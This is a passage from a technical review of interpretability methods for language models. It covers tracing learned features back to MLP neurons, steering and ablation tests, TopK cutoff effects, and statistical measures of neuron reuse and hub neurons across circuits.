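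Hand selection weakens this evidence. The groups contain only 9% of the traced neurons, and Arora and colleagues chose them partly because their descriptions fitted a known answer. They had also removed by hand 12 neurons that appeared in their circuits for every dataset. They did not test random groups of the same size for comparison. They steered at six strengths and show only a selection of the results, which gives each group several chances to succeed. If each strength had an independent 10% chance of producing a suitable answer by luck, at least one of the six would do so 47% of the time. The experiment shows that small groups of neurons can control the answer in a sensible way, but not that these 23 account for how the model normally reaches it.

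The descriptions are also an uncertain guide. One of the two "Dallas" neurons is mainly about Houston, and the other covers various places in Texas. One "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". A study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the answer when the researchers steered it. This shows that a plausible description is not enough to identify which unit affects the answer. It does not show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose the groups to have this property, and they tested features rather than neurons.

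Arora and colleagues' test of a single neuron is stronger in some ways. They took the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group, in layer 23, and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2, never reversing it, on all 50 questions in their dataset. For most questions, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore had much the same role across many questions, although they were all worded similarly.

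### Grouping the neurons automatically

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, leaves less to human choice. It describes each neuron with two lists: how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token. The program groups neurons only if both lists are similar, which helps separate neurons with opposite effects. People still choose the number of groups.

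They sorted the neurons from the state capitals questions into 64 groups and set each group to zero on the Dallas question. The intact model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Most groups had little effect on their own, but three stood out:

- Without a group labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%.
- Without one labelled "Dallas Texas", "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.
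- Without a group that opposes southern capitals, "Austin" rose to 98.4%.

This supports the general findings from the hand-picked groups. It is also a cleaner test, because every group received the same treatment and none had its activations reversed. The many groups with little effect may be redundant, but testing them one at a time cannot show whether they are.

In another experiment, they studied a prompt that sometimes leads the same model to give harmful medical advice. They first measured, across about 150 variants of the prompt, whether each group's attribution score rose or fell with the rate of harmful answers. They then steered the groups on the original prompt, where the model gave harmful answers 28% of the time:

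| Group's label | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful answers when zeroed | When doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

A group with a negative correlation should produce more harmful answers when zeroed and fewer when doubled. Only the first two groups in the table had the effects their correlations predict both when zeroed and when doubled. The "medication safety deflection" group had the opposite effect to the one its label and correlation suggest. Each figure comes from only 50 answers, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the fall from 28% to 0% probably isn't. Arora and colleagues think the "urgent medication reminders" group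 is responsible for following instructions in general.

They also found that zeroing the first group raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%, so some of its effect may reflect wider damage. When we test a feature's circuit, we can check for such damage by recording how much the ablation changes unrelated features.

### When the target feature has competitors

So far, the test has used the feature score. Predicting whether the feature will be active after an ablation is harder for a TopK SAE, because features compete for places in the top k. Karl Li (2026) studied this competition in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, using pairs of SAEs on neighbouring layers of small language models. He removed one active feature at the earlier layer, ran the model to the next layer and checked which features the second SAE selected.

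The selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases across five public pairs of SAEs. Usually there is an inactive feature just below the cutoff, so a small change can push it into the top k and push another feature out. Take an SAE with k = 2 and three features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Activation before | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Score after | 5.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
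| Activation after | 5.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

No score moved by more than 0.2, but two activations moved by 2.0. An ordinary attribution graph keeps the originally selected features, so even if it predicted the scores perfectly, it would give activations of 5.0, 1.8 and 0. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score and then selects the top k again.

He measures error as the size of the mistake in the predicted change divided by the size of the actual change. A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and predicting no change gives an error of 1. In the example, the ordinary graph's error is 0.95. For SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, selecting again cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. The remaining error comes from the model's nonlinearity.

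Two comparisons support Li's explanation. First, the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075 for a pair of SAEs that use ReLU, where features do not compete and an activation grows gradually from zero. Second, Li predicted every score but kept the old cutoff. The median error, averaged over removals and milder changes, was then 0.516, compared with 0.033 when he selected features again, so most of the improvement comes from letting the cutoff move.

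The advantage shrinks when several features are removed together, because larger changes are less linear. With 16 features removed, which is every active feature in the public Pythia-70M pair, the margin graph had a slightly larger error than the ordinary one (0.670 compared with 0.631). Integrated gradients followed by a new selection kept the error to at most 0.124. But rerunning the model is a better way to test a circuit, because it gives the exact answer and, on a data-centre GPU, was also faster than building the margin graph. For 16 features, each removed, weakened by 50% and weakened by 10%, rerunning the model took 2.9 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 for building the graph.

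Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li wrote each graph's predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and measured the change in the model's preference for verbs that agree with their subjects. The margin graph's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph. Predicting no change had a lower error than the margin graph, at 0.237.

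This happened because swapping one feature for another changes the SAE's reconstruction much more than it changes the model's activations. In the example, the reconstruction loses 2.0 times one decoder vector and gains 2.0 times another, even though the scores hardly changed. In the real model, the reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess. Li kept the old reconstruction error when he wrote the activations back, so the excess remained. A feature that switches on after an ablation may only have crossed the cutoff, so we can't assume that the model has started a new computation.

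Li removed features, not neurons, so applying this to neuron circuits is an inference. It is reasonable because both interventions change the dictionary's input by subtracting a scaled vector from the residual stream. Zeroing a neuron subtracts its activation times its write vector, and removing a feature subtracts its strength times its decoder vector. But zeroing one neuron may cause a smaller change than removing one feature, and smaller changes affected the selection less. When Li weakened a feature by 10% instead of removing it, the selection changed in only 19% to 25% of cases.

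### Comparing SAEs from different training runs

The cutoff also affects whether a circuit looks the same with a different SAE. Li trained SAEs on the same two layers of Pythia-70M several times from different random starting points. A feature from one run often had no single counterpart in another, so he approximated each feature's encoder and decoder vectors with small combinations of vectors from the other run. This let him rebuild one run's attribution graph from another's.

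The rebuilt graph captured 85% of the total squared size of the connections between features that were active in the first run. Keeping only the features that were active in the second run reduced this to 47%. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. Restoring the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%.

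We can work out what this implies for neurons from the direct contribution formula. Suppose a feature's encoder vector e is 0.6e₁ + 0.4e₂, where e₁ and e₂ belong to two features in another SAE. Neuron n's contribution is then

aₙ(e · wₙ) = 0.6aₙ(e₁ · wₙ) + 0.4aₙ(e₂ · wₙ)

This holds even if the second feature is inactive. If we traced only active features in the other SAE, we would lose the second term and might conclude that different neurons drive the feature, although the model is the same. To compare neuron circuits between SAEs, we should therefore trace the scores of both active features and features just below the cutoff.

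## Measuring how often neurons are reused

Once we have circuits for many features, we can count how many circuits contain each neuron, which is the neuron's degree. A neuron's degree can change a lot with choices unrelated to the network, so we need more than one measure of reuse and a chance model to compare them with.

### The feature-by-neuron table

We start with a table that has one row per feature and one column per neuron. Each cell holds the neuron's attribution score for that feature, averaged over the passages we traced. To stop features with large scores from dominating, we take absolute values and divide each row by its total, so that every cell is a share of its feature's score:

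| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Feature 2 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Feature 3 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Feature 4 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

A neuron's degree is the number of cells in its column that reach the cutoff. Its total weight is the sum of the column, which needs no cutoff. A third measure, the participation ratio, estimates how many features the neuron effectively contributes to:

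participation ratio = (sum of the column)² / (sum of the squared entries)

The ratio is 1 if all of a neuron's weight goes to one feature, and 4 if the neuron contributes equally to all four.

| Neuron | Degree at 0.10 | Degree at 0.12 | Degree at 0.15 | Total weight | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.76 | 2.84 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 2.12 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.85 |
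| D | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 3.24 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.82 |
| F | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.71 |

At a cutoff of 0.12, neuron A is in all four circuits and every other neuron is in one, so A looks like a hub. At 0.15, every neuron, including A, is in exactly one circuit. Neuron E has the largest total weight, but 72% of it goes to feature 3. Neuron D has the highest participation ratio despite having the smallest total weight, because the ratio measures how evenly a neuron's weight is spread across features, regardless of the total. A neuron that added the same tiny amount to every feature would get the highest possible ratio. It is therefore safest to report degree at several cutoffs and to use the participation ratio only for neurons with a substantial total weight.

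We can also compare whole circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. At a cutoff of 0.12, the circuits of features 1 and 2 share neuron A and contain four neurons between them, so their overlap is 0.25. At a cutoff of 0.15, every pair has an overlap of zero.

Li and Subramani measure reuse across a whole collection of circuits with Reuse@P. The consensus set contains every unit that appears in at least P% of the circuits, and Reuse@P is the share of a circuit that belongs to this set, averaged over all the circuits. They apply it to circuits for different inputs of one task, but the calculation also works for different features. In the example, at a cutoff of 0.12 and P = 50%, the consensus set is just neuron A. It makes up a third of feature 2's circuit and half of each of the others, so Reuse@50 is 46%. Weighting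 the neurons by their scores lowers A's average share to 26%, because A contributes little to three of the four features.

### How much reuse to expect by chance

Suppose we trace 1,000 features, and each one's circuit is a random 100 of 10,000 neurons. A given neuron then has a 1% chance of being in each circuit, so

expected degree = 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

standard deviation = √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

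Among 10,000 neurons, we should expect about 30 to have a degree of 20 or more by chance, and one to reach 24. So a degree of 20 is weak evidence that a neuron is special, even though it is twice the average.

Circuits also overlap by chance. If two random circuits each contain a share f of the neurons, their expected Jaccard overlap is close to f / (2 − f). If each contains 10% of the neurons, this is 0.1 / 1.9, or about 0.05.

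A fair model of chance overlap has to preserve some properties of real circuits, such as their size, because real circuits are not random draws from interchangeable neurons. If one circuit has 10 neurons and another has 1,000, their Jaccard overlap cannot exceed 0.01, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Dividing the number of shared neurons by the size of the smaller circuit avoids this problem.

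The model should also keep the number of neurons each circuit has in each layer. If all 1,000 circuits draw their 100 neurons from the same layer of 1,000, the average degree in that layer is 100, so even an average neuron there would look like a hub compared with the expected 10. When the features come from several layers, early neurons also have more chances to be counted, because a neuron in layer 2 can contribute to features in any later layer, while one in layer 20 can contribute only to features in the last few.

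A neuron's activity can also affect how often it is reused, because a neuron that is active on half of all tokens can contribute to many more features than one that is active on one token in a thousand. To account for this, we can sort the neurons of each layer into groups whose typical output on ordinary text is about the same size. We then replace every neuron in every circuit with a random member of its group, recount the degrees, and repeat this many times. If a neuron's real degree is far above its degrees in these random circuits, its activity and layer don't explain how often it recurs.

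Some shuffles keep each neuron's frequency fixed, so they can't test whether a neuron appears more often than chance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) traced Llama-3.1-8B's most likely next token on 10 million pieces of text and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They set apart 17 "always on" neurons that made the top five on more than 20% of the texts. With 14,336 neurons per layer, random selection would put a given neuron in the top five on 0.035% of texts, so each of these 17 appeared more than 570 times as often as expected by chance.

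Such frequent neurons often appear together by chance. Two neurons that are each in 200 of 1,000 circuits should appear together in about 40 of them by chance. For two that are each in 10 circuits, the expected number is 0.1, so five joint appearances would be striking. Shilov and colleagues therefore compared each pair's count with the number expected from the two neurons' separate frequencies. They linked the pairs that appeared together unusually often and divided the resulting network into groups of up to 128 neurons.

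They then tested the groups on new text. A group passed if, in at least one layer, removing its neurons clearly changed the prediction, but keeping them and removing almost all the layer's other neurons did not. When they used a million texts to find the groups, at least one group passed on 9.94% of the test texts. This fell to 2.91% when they shuffled neurons between groups, keeping each group's size and layers and each neuron's frequency. Most of the result therefore depends on which neurons the method grouped, though the shuffled groups still reached almost 30% of the original rate. Because the shuffle leaves every neuron's frequency unchanged, they cannot use it to test whether a frequency is surprisingly high.

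### Merging near-copies of a feature

Suppose a neuron drives only one feature, and we train a larger dictionary that replaces this feature with ten near-copies. The neuron's degree and participation ratio both rise from 1 to 10. The circuits of the ten features also overlap almost completely, which raises the average Jaccard overlap.

To correct for this, we can group the near-copies before counting. We compare the encoder vectors of features in the same dictionary, because these determine which neurons contribute, and group features whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. Each group then counts as one feature. Equivalently, each of the ten copies adds one tenth to the neuron's degree, which brings it back to 1. The similarity threshold is a matter of judgement, so it makes sense to repeat the count with a few different thresholds. We shouldn't group features by how similar their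 circuits are, since that would remove the reuse we are trying to measure.

The amount of splitting depends on how the dictionary was trained. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) uses similarity between vectors in a dictionary as a sign of splitting. In nearly every comparison, the vectors in ordinary SAEs were more similar to each other than those in SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, so ordinary SAEs would probably inflate degrees more.

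Many splits do not produce near-copies. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that identify a word's first letter. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". Whether to count these as one feature or two depends on what we want to know. To detect such splits, they trained a simple classifier to recognise the letter from the best feature, then from the best two, and so on. A large improvement from adding a feature suggests that the concept is split across the features used. This method works only for concepts we have chosen in advance.

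Chanin and colleagues also describe a related problem, absorption, that merging cannot fix. They found it in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested. In one, a feature was active on most words starting with "s" but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" carried the first-letter information instead. On that word, the neurons that detect the letter would probably appear in the circuit for "short" and not in the circuit for the letter. A neuron with one consistent function could therefore have a degree well above 1, because the dictionary divides that function among many features.

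### Reuse across inputs of the same task

The best measurements of reuse are across inputs and tasks rather than learned features. Li and Subramani measured reuse on the models and tasks from their necessity tests, using 1,000 inputs per task and the probability of the correct answer as the target. They defined each input's circuit as the top 10% of units. The units were either MLP neurons or whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks).

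| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median Reuse@50, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median Reuse@50, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

In the first two rows, most of an input's component circuit recurs across the task, while most of its neuron circuit does not. Stricter versions of the measure widen the difference. Under EAP-IG, components that appeared for every input still made up an average of 38.5% of each circuit. For neurons, reuse was below 2% at P = 75% and effectively zero at 85%.

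The neuron figure is low, but higher than chance would produce. If each input's circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, a neuron would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 circuits, and practically none would appear in 500 or more. The share is small partly because the circuits are large. In these models, 3.9% of an average circuit is about 900 to 1,400 neurons, while Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject-verb agreement.

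Reuse@P would be low if circuits shared a small stable core but varied in a long tail, and the circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report suggest this pattern. For addition in Gemma 2 2B under EAP-IG, the consensus set contains about 350 neurons when each input's circuit is the top 1% of neurons, and about 850 when it is the top 10%. Reuse is therefore at most 15% in the smaller circuits and 4% in the larger ones. The limit is also higher at 1% for the other five tasks, though only slightly for some.

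The published values may be upper limits. For Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani report an average Reuse@50 of 9.4% and an average consensus set of 2,242 neurons, which is also 9.4% of the 23,962 neurons in one input's circuit. Under their formula, the two percentages match only if every consensus neuron is in every input's circuit, and hardly any neurons are that consistent. They may have divided the sizes of the two sets instead of averaging the overlap, which could make the published values up to twice what the formula would give. The contrast would remain even then, because half of 88.6% is still far more than 3.9%.

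Interchangeable neurons could also lower the count. One of Shilov and colleagues' groups consists of six neurons, in six layers, that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". On 100 texts, removing any one of the six hardly affected the prediction, but removing all six changed it greatly. If different inputs rely on different members of such a group, counting groups would show more reuse than counting neurons. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron was enough to disrupt the prediction.

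Reuse can also change during training. Li and Subramani tracked how much of each circuit in OLMo-2-1B came from components present for at least 95% of inputs. This share peaked at 44% to 67%, depending on the task, within the first 32 billion tokens of training. For most of the rest of the main training run, it was between 0% and 26%.

### Reuse across tasks

A unit that recurs on every addition problem may be part of how the model adds, or it may be something that the model needs for any text. To separate these cases, Li and Subramani ablate each task's consensus circuit and measure accuracy on all six tasks:

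specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits

If, for example, ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 30 points on average, the gap is 30 points. In the table, the gap was close to 30 points for neuron circuits but small for component circuits. The neuron gaps were larger with mean ablation, at 36.1 points for EAP-IG and 30.7 for RelP. They shrank to 18.1 and 14.8 points when each input's circuit was the top 30% of neurons. The recipient task was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit had no effect.

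Much of the overlap between component circuits comes from how many components of each type they contain. In Gemma 2 2B, the average task circuit under EAP-IG contains about 22 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and one or two attention heads. Random circuits with the same number of each would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.64, compared with roughly 0.8 for the real circuits. Random circuits chosen without regard to component type would have an overlap of about 0.05. Each MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block without sharing any neurons.

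Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, had presented shared components more optimistically. They compared how GPT-2 Medium names the recipient of an object with how it gives the colour of one object from a list. Both tasks require the model to find the right item in the text and copy it. They analysed only attention heads. The two circuits contained 32 different heads in total, and 25 of these were in both. The 78% overlap they report is therefore a Jaccard overlap, and random circuits of the same sizes would have an overlap of about 4%.

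Merullo and colleagues also found evidence that the shared heads do similar work in both tasks. The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Four heads important in the recipient task contributed little or nothing useful to the colour task, and when the researchers made them behave as they do in the recipient task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads that copy the answer responded as expected from the recipient circuit. These results are stronger evidence of a shared method than the overlap alone.

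Less similar tasks shared a much smaller fraction of their components. Only 3 of the 18 components in a circuit for choosing a later year were also in the recipient circuit. Merullo and colleagues report this as 16.7%, dividing by the size of the later-year circuit alone. The Jaccard overlap is about 7%, and this is the figure to compare with 78%.

The same two tasks shared fewer heads in larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were shared in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, several of the heads for the recipient task in GPT-2 XL did the same job in the colour task. Counting shared units can therefore miss reuse of a method when several units in the model can carry it out.

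Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of shared components did not distinguish a common method from parts that every task needs. Their own component circuits overlapped even for unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, so a high overlap between components is not enough to establish a shared method. This does not refute Merullo and colleagues' result, which rests on heads rather than MLP blocks and includes a test of what those heads do.

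The Jaccard overlap between neuron circuits was at most 0.19 for any two tasks, except the two sets of science questions from the same benchmark, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. But this measure understates some of the reuse because the circuits differ so much in size. In Gemma 2 2B under EAP-IG, the circuit for the harder science questions has 173 neurons and the one for the colour questions has about 6,900. Even if the larger circuit contained all 173, their Jaccard overlap would be only about 0.025.

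We can instead measure the share of a circuit's neurons that also appear in another task's circuit. For the harder science questions, this share averages 36%, compared with about 1% by chance. Much of this overlap probably comes from the easier science questions and the colour questions, which have the same multiple-choice format. For addition, the share is 3%, again compared with about 1% by chance. Differences in how active neurons are might explain this small excess.

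Related tasks can share neurons to a much greater extent. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary addition, and then converts 14 to February. The paper identifies 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, that the model uses for both ordinary sums and questions about cyclic concepts such as months.

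The selection method may have favoured shared neurons. According to Shilov and colleagues, Feucht and colleagues first found the directions that carry the answer and then chose neurons that write along them. But Shilov and colleagues' attribution scores, which did not use those directions, recovered many of the same neurons. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in the layer included 17 of the 28 for addition and 14 of the 15 that Shilov and colleagues list for weekdays. The 28 neurons are also too few to raise Reuse@P noticeably in a circuit of 20,000 or more neurons, even if the model uses them consistently.

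### Circuits made of SAE features

Individual neurons might recur rarely because they are the wrong units. If so, circuits made of learned features should be more consistent. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B by building circuits from the features of SAEs on the residual stream after each layer. The target was still the correct answer.

| Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG | Components | Neurons | SAE features |
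|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse@50 | 91% to 100% | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap, as a share of intact accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average number of units in a task's circuit | 23 | 2,242 | 226 |

Feature circuits had a tenth as many units as neuron circuits and were about as specific. They were somewhat more consistent on average, mostly because of addition, where reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. The percentages are not perfectly comparable, because each feature circuit was the top 10% of only those features whose activation differed between the original and contrasting inputs.

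Li and Subramani also checked whether feature splitting was keeping reuse low. They repeated the test with SAEs four times as large on the three tasks with the highest reuse. Reuse stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on the third, addition, so splitting does not seem to be the main cause of the low reuse.

The recipient task shows that units can recur often without being important. Ablating the 256 features that recurred on at least half of the inputs left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each input's own top 10% of features made the correct name at least 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from one input to the next. A count of neurons across learned features could be misleading in the same way if the highest-degree neurons respond to something all the traced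 passages share.

### The closest counts across features

No published study seems to have traced a large set of learned features back to neurons and reported each neuron's degree. Shabalin and Piotrowski provide the nearest count for neurons, but they used weights rather than attribution to look for transcoder features that are close copies of a neuron. In a transcoder with about 262,000 features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, most neurons that had a copy had only a few, with a median of 2 and a mean of 2.5. These were typically one copy for the neuron's positive activations and one for its negative ones, plus an occasional duplicate.

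Dictionary size affected this count less than we might expect. In another set of transcoders for the same layer, the share of neurons with at least one copy rose from 78% with 32,000 features to 93% with 256,000, then stayed about the same up to a million. Near-copies of single neurons therefore do not seem to keep multiplying as a dictionary grows.

The matching rule counts only features that resemble a neuron, so a median of 2 does not mean that a neuron typically contributes to two features. The rule excludes all features in which the neuron is one of many contributors, which are the ones that could make it a hub. It also excludes later features that the neuron helps activate.

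In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) intervened on Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, to count connections between features rather than from neurons to features. Kendiukhov removed each of 4,065 SAE features in one layer and counted the features in three later layers that changed substantially and consistently. Each removed feature affected 343 others on average (median 284), but 72 affected more than 1,000 and one affected 2,138.

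If the same number of connections were spread uniformly at random, the number per feature would have a standard deviation of about 18, and nearly every feature would have between 290 and 400. Uniform chance therefore doesn't explain the hubs. But features that are active more often or more strongly could have more connections for that reason alone, so we would want a chance model that accounts for activity.

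When we measure neuron reuse, we should trace a random sample of features, not only the ones that are easy to describe. In this study, 8 of the 20 features with the most connections matched no known biology, so a selection based on clear labels would have left them out. Kendiukhov's earlier work covered only 30 features, chosen because they matched known biology, and found an average of 1,737 connections each, compared with 343 in this study. Most of that difference probably comes from looking at 12 later layers instead of three, since the averages per layer are 145 and 114.

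## Finding out why a hub neuron is a hub

A high degree does not tell us what a neuron does. The neuron may perform a step that hundreds of features need, or it may just be so large and so constantly active that it passes the cutoff in every circuit. The possible causes predict different results in a few simple tests:

| Possible cause | What we should find |
|---|---|
| Near-duplicate features | The degree collapses once we group features with similar encoder vectors |
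| The neuron is nearly always active | It is about as active on random text as on the traced passages, and its contributions shrink when we measure them from its own average |
| The neuron's output is large | Its write vector overlaps with the features' encoder vectors no more than chance predicts, and it raises about as many feature scores as it lowers |
| Many features share one concept | It is quiet on most random text, the passages that activate it have something in common, and its contributions mostly have the same sign |
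| Many features need a general operation | It is active on unrelated texts, and one rule predicts which features it raises and which it lowers |
| The neuron combines unrelated concepts | It is active on several kinds of passage with nothing in common, each with its own group of features |

A neuron can be a hub for more than one reason. Grouping near-duplicate features is a sensible first step because it requires no new runs of the model.

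### Neurons that are nearly always active

To see how active a hub is, we run the model on ordinary text that we did not choose for any feature. The traced passages are unrepresentative because we picked each one for activating some feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that even transcoder features that closely copy neurons are active only about a third as often as the neurons they match.

If the hub is active on nearly all text, we recompute its contributions using its average activation as the baseline. A neuron with an activation of 8.2 on the passage and an average of 8.0 on ordinary text keeps only about 2% of its contribution. It adds almost the same amount to the feature's score on every text, so it can't explain why the feature is active on this passage in particular.

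The 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues removed from their circuits by hand are probably of this kind. They had traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for state capitals, addition, antonyms in several languages and the model's assumptions about its user. The 12 neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions. Arora and colleagues describe them as always activated and therefore unlikely to carry information about a particular task. The scores used a baseline of zero, which favours such neurons. Each of the 12 is in a different layer, between layers 2 and 23.

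The list doesn't include activation frequencies or ablation results, and the prompt format is another possible explanation. All the prompts used a similar chat format and ended with the start of an answer, "Answer:", so neurons that respond to this format would also appear in every dataset. Running the model on text without the format would distinguish the two explanations. Shilov and colleagues found 17 "always on" neurons on ordinary text in the base version of the same model, which makes the first explanation more plausible.

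Arora and colleagues ran another test that would work for hubs. They traced addition problems for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and measured how well each neuron's attribution score separates problems with a given property from the rest. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the score is higher on a random problem with the property than on a random problem without it. A value of 0.5 means the score carries no information about the property. For each possible last digit of the answer, they found a neuron with a value of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

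An always-active hub should have an AUROC near 0.5 for every property we try. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a neuron that scores 5.01 on every example in one group and 5.00 on every example in the other gets an AUROC of 1. We should therefore also check how large the difference is.

A neuron that is always active can still be useful. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) examined three small models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* and found that almost all of the most frequently active neurons have input and output vectors that point in nearly opposite directions. When such a neuron is active, it subtracts from the direction it responds to, which could be a form of regulation that the model needs on any text. Gurnee and colleagues list the pattern among the results they do not fully understand.

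### Large outputs and the direction they point in

A neuron with a large output contributes to many features by accident. If a feature's encoder vector has length 1, then

direct contribution = (activation × length of write vector) × cosine between write vector and encoder vector

In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Suppose we keep contributions with an absolute value of at least 0.25. A neuron with an output of length 32 typically contributes about 0.5 in absolute value to an unrelated feature, and it passes the cutoff for about 62% of such features. A neuron with an output of length 4 would pass for fewer than one in 10,000.

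We can recognise this effect from the cosines. If they are mostly around 0.016 in magnitude and are positive about as often as negative, the neuron's size explains its degree. Cosines of 0.2 would be far too large to arise by chance. Real encoder vectors are not random directions, so it is better to compare the hub's cosines with those of other neurons in its layer.

The length of a neuron's write vector means little on its own, because the neuron may rarely be active. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the neurons with the largest weights in a GPT-2 medium model respond to the token that marks the start of a text. Attention can still carry their output to later tokens, so they could appear in many circuits. It is therefore worth recording which token a hub acts on.

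When many features share a concept, the cosines between their encoder vectors and the neuron's write vector should be larger than chance and mostly have the same sign. One possible example is a neuron in layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B that Arora and colleagues found in their subject-verb agreement circuits. It is active on plural words in several languages, including English acronyms such as "EVs" and a plural form of a Russian word for "deep blue". Separate features for English acronyms and Russian adjectives could both depend on this neuron without being near-duplicates. If two encoder vectors each have a cosine of 0.3 with the write vector, the shared direction adds only 0.09 to the cosine between them.

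For gated neurons, we should count positive and negative activations separately. Another neuron in the same circuits activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A single degree for this neuron would combine two sets of features that it drives on different texts.

Finally, we can ablate the hub and compare the effect with that of ablating other neurons in the same layer that have similarly large outputs. If ablating those neurons changes as many feature scores by similar amounts, the hub is not special. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a similar comparison for features. Zeroing the 30 features that recurred most across 200 attribution graphs of Qwen3-14B lowered the measured output probability by 0.367 on average, while zeroing random features lowered it by 0.016.

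That gap rules out the idea that any features would give the same result, but it rules out size as the explanation only if the random features were equally active. The same work checked which tokens activate the hubs in a smaller Qwen3 model. The hubs in layers 14 and 18 were active on the user's own content, which is evidence that they do more than respond to the prompt's format.

### Universal, entropy and token-frequency neurons

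Two studies from 2024 found neurons that seem to perform general operations. Gurnee and colleagues first asked whether the same neurons appear each time a model is trained. They compared five GPT-2 medium models with different random starting points on 100 million tokens, matching each neuron in one model to the neurons that behaved most like it in the others. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons matched with a correlation at least 0.5 above a random baseline. Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons universal.

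A universal neuron is one that recurs across training runs. It isn't necessarily a hub, because it may not be reused across many features. Most universal neurons were rarely active and responded to something specific, such as a particular letter, a preceding comma or medical text. Most neurons that were nearly always active were not universal.

One exception to this narrow pattern was a neuron in the last layer with the 15th-largest weights in the model. Despite its large weights, it hardly changed the score of any next token relative to the others. It acts through the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size before a last matrix turns it into token scores. The neuron makes the stream larger by writing in directions that barely affect the matrix's output, so the normalisation shrinks everything else in the stream.

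Suppose the only two possible tokens have scores of 4 and 2. If the stream's size doubles, the scores become 2 and 1. The first token is still more likely, but its probability falls from 88% to 73%. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron with this effect an entropy neuron, because entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

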